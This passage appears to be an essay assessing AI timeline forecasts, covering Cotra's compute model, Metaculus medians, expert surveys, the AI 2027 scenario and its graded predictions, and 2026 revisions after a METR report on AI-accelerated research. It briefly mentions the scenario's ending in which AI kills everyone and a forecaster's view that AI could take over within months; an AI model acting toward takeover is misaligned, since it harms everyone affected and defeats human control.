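The spending input has held up well, since at least one training run has cost more than $1 billion. Chip prices have fallen at about the rate Cotra assumed. The input for algorithmic progress has held up badly. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study that measured the benefit of Chinchilla's training rule, estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every 2.5 years reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000.

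At the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, effective computing power takes 26 years to grow ten-billionfold. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress to the faster one shortens this to 14 years. Both figures ignore the limits she put on spending and on the total gain from algorithms. The eight-month figure is for predicting text, though, and progress towards a system nobody has trained might be slower or faster.

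In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She had come to think that AI could be transformative at a lower level of ability, since it might first speed up AI research. She also thought that short tasks with quick feedback might be enough to train it.

Yudkowsky correctly identified the weak point in Cotra's model when he said that nobody could know how much better algorithms would get. But he gave no date or distribution of his own, so he can be scored against her only on his view that 2050 was too late. Other people could also use her model to find and measure the error. The most important input, the amount of training that transformative AI requires, remains unknown.

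### How the crowd's date moved

Metaculus users have been forecasting "the first general AI system" since August 2020. Their median has moved a long way:

| When | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
| Later in 2026 | November 2030 | 4 |

The first three dates come from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fourth from an old copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the fifth from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. The last Metaculus forecast before November's news gives a 25% chance by March 2028 and 75% by October 2036.

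Until 2025 every change in the table was towards an earlier date, so a bet in 2022 that the date would keep moving earlier would have won. This suggests that the crowd was reacting too slowly. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were real news, but a well-calibrated crowd would have allowed for the possibility of such news. The evidence isn't strong, because there were only a few large changes and the crowd grew from about 1,500 forecasters in early 2025 to 1,900 in 2026. The date then moved later by three years and most of the way back, so its direction is no longer easy to predict.

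Metaculus users have already missed one date for an easier milestone, "weakly general" AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that they expected it in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had forecast in early 2020. The median forecast has since moved to September 2027.

### Different events with similar names

These forecasts use different definitions of human-level AI:

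| Forecasters | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | About 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, does well on knowledge and programming tests, and has general robotic skills | November 2030 |
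| AI experts, spring 2026 | Most of their panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The second and third rows both come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. The two surveys asked almost the same questions, so the wording doesn't explain the shift. The gap between the two dates is still larger than either shift, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the surveys.

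The Metaculus definition is harder to meet than the others in one way, because a system that can do all office work still fails if it can't control a robot. It may be easier in another way, because a system could pass every one of its tests and still be unable to act independently enough to replace a worker, according to an author whose warning Longterm Wiki summarises.

The expert panel has the most detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts' 50% date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Without that assumption, the 50% date is later, around 2057 by linear interpolation between the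 experts' 50% and 75% dates. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their 50% date under the same assumption was 2047.

The panel provides a cleaner record of revisions than Metaculus because the same people can answer again. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved slightly in the same direction as most other forecasters that spring.

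### Scenarios from 2021 and 2024

A scenario is a story about the future with dates in it, so it forecasts both direction and date. It will almost never come true as written. If it contains 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1%. It makes more sense to check whether the predicted events happened for the predicted reasons, in the predicted order, and how quickly.

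Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It forecasts each year from 2022 to 2026. He foresaw chatbots that were fun to talk to but unreliable, a wave of hype, training runs costing over $100 million, US limits on chip exports, and systems that work through problems in several steps. He also expected AI assistants to become really useful in 2026, and coding agents took off that winter.

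Kokotajlo was less accurate on the details. He thought AI would first match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and that assistants would grow out of that work. Meta's Cicero program was already playing Diplomacy at a high level in November 2022, and today's agents came more from training on mathematics and code. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories much more than they have so far.

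The story was very good as a directional forecast, and few people were saying such things in 2021. Its dates are harder to judge, because it has no resolution criteria and people remember it partly because it did well. Other scenarios written at the time may have been just as confident and much less accurate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, extended trends to reach a date. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he estimated that computing power and better algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten together. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Reaching the end of 2027 without AGI would not refute that claim, because plausible things often don't happen. His statement that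 AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 could more easily be proved wrong, and it has come true for a great many written tasks.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is the best known of these scenarios. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Unreliable agents appear in mid-2025. Coding becomes largely automated in early 2026, and China's government then brings its AI companies together. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which helps to build better AI researchers, and superintelligence follows by about the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and the AI eventually kills everyone, and another in which OpenBrain slows down and things go better.

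*AI 2027*'s authors have explained that 2027 was their *modal* year for human-level AI, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later, so they didn't think arrival in 2027 was more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 10% chance, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is after 2029. Such a forecaster would not be refuted if human-level AI didn't arrive in 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to correct them.

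The AI 2027 scenario also included many numerical predictions, so it could be graded before 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, calculates a pace multiplier (actual speed divided by predicted speed) for each numerical prediction.

For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted. Measured in doublings of the odds instead of percentage points, it was about a sixth as fast. This is only an illustration, because one benchmark over a few months is weak evidence about AI as a whole.

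The authors combined 15 predictions and concluded that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. These are some of the individual results, with a later one from Todd:

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
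| Annualised revenue of the top company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The 65% comes from grouping the 15 predictions by subject before averaging. A plain average gives 75%, because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The forecasters grouped them because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of how capable AI was becoming. The result for METR's time horizon also depends on which of two curves is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error.

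They also thought most of the claims without numbers were right, including the prediction that agents would be impressive but bungle tasks. They noted that some had been easy, such as a long passage about companies training models to follow a written set of principles, which companies already did when they wrote it. A reader who graded the story independently gave its prediction of "frequently" updated models a grade between B- and B, and complained that it never defined "frequently".

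In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. They had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the bad miss on SWE-bench, which may explain some of the increase. They also recorded some failed predictions. China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, the leading American companies were less secure than in the story, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had barely moved.

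Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period. That seems fair for its direction and for its pace up to 2026. However, most of the scenario's striking claims are about 2027, and a forecaster could be right about the slower progress before then and still be wrong about what follows.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

While grading the scenario, the same people kept changing their own dates for several milestones. One is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which has arrived when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

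| When | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland, a co-author |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year, median somewhat later | Superhuman coder by 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder by late 2029 | Automated coder by early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 | Automated coder by mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
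| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

Several results in 2025 were disappointing. Progress on SWE-bench was slow, and in a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, including at the time they published the scenario.

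AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecasts moved earlier again in April. New models had stayed on the fast trend in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It rests more on a personal impression than on a measurement, while the other changes rest on public data.

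By August they had three ways to estimate the date, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him "basically the same answer, independently", but he had supplied the guesses that went into each. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledged that they may have been biased towards confirming what they already believed, and three months later they abandoned the answer.

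### The November update

The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) on a combined index of test scores, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR also guessed that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

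Those two figures imply that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. On this measure, 19 months of real time had covered 24 months of the scenario, about 1.3 times the scenario's pace. In August, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. The result came less than three months after that forecast and amounts to a surprise of more than 4.6 bits.

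The update's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The expert panel had given a 25% chance that AI would beat strong professionals by 2039, assuming it does so this century. That is an easier standard of ability, so the definitions can't explain why the panel's date is so much later. Most of the gap must be real disagreement, although the panel does require agreement among its members, which might take a few years, and it answered in the spring, before METR's report.

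To check the new date, the authors tried several simpler calculations. One extrapolates the recent improvement in AI's research judgment and gives July or September 2027. Another extrapolates Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's figures, the median was February 2027. The results are fairly close together, but most of them use data from a single company and would share any error in it.

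The evidence is also weaker than the size of the revision suggests. METR found that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave a speed-up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. If the true factor is 1.1 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by only 8%. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, and AI does best on such tasks. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

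### Responsive or unstable?

There is a good case that forecasters should revise their dates this way. The group moved its dates later when AI disappointed them and earlier when it surprised them, published the reasons each time, and didn't defend the date in their most famous work. Nobody could have predicted the direction of each change from the direction of the one before. The Metaculus date looked worse on that test when it was moving steadily earlier. The group's model was wrong in August, but they had published a probability for the speed-up, so everyone could see how wrong it was.

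The opposing argument is that a forecast that moves out by two years and back again within twenty months isn't much use for long-term planning. In August 2026 Lifland was glad he had once forecast a superhuman coder for 2030 instead of December 2028, the date his model gave, and thought 2030 looked closer to right. By November he expected AI to replace the best researchers, a harder job, before December 2028. A forecaster whose dates change this quickly was probably too confident in either the later dates or the earlier ones.

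*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) offers some support for this second view. The mood about AI was bleak in October 2025, when the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later he was comparing newer agents to an alien tool. Yet an index that combines about 40 benchmarks had been rising at a faster rate since September 2024, and GPT-5, which the public considered a flop, was on that trend. People who had followed the index would have had less reason to switch to later dates in 2025, and less reason to return to earlier ones afterwards.

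Many forecasters changed their minds in the same direction at about the same time, perhaps because they were learning from the same evidence or from each other. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from after METR's report that show the same pattern. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, whose guests had explained in 2025 why AI couldn't yet do most jobs, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040 before he lost the Olympiad bet, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The collection also includes many sceptics.

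Both readings can be partly true. The direction of each revision seems justified by what the forecasters had just learned, but the size suggests that their ranges were too narrow. If a superhuman AI researcher hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, the November forecast will have given the higher probability to the wrong outcome. The 35 to 65% for the harder milestone can be scored on the same day.

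Since August, however, the forecasters have made their dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. In November they called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If the companies agree to pause, that condition won't be met and the 2027 date can't be checked.
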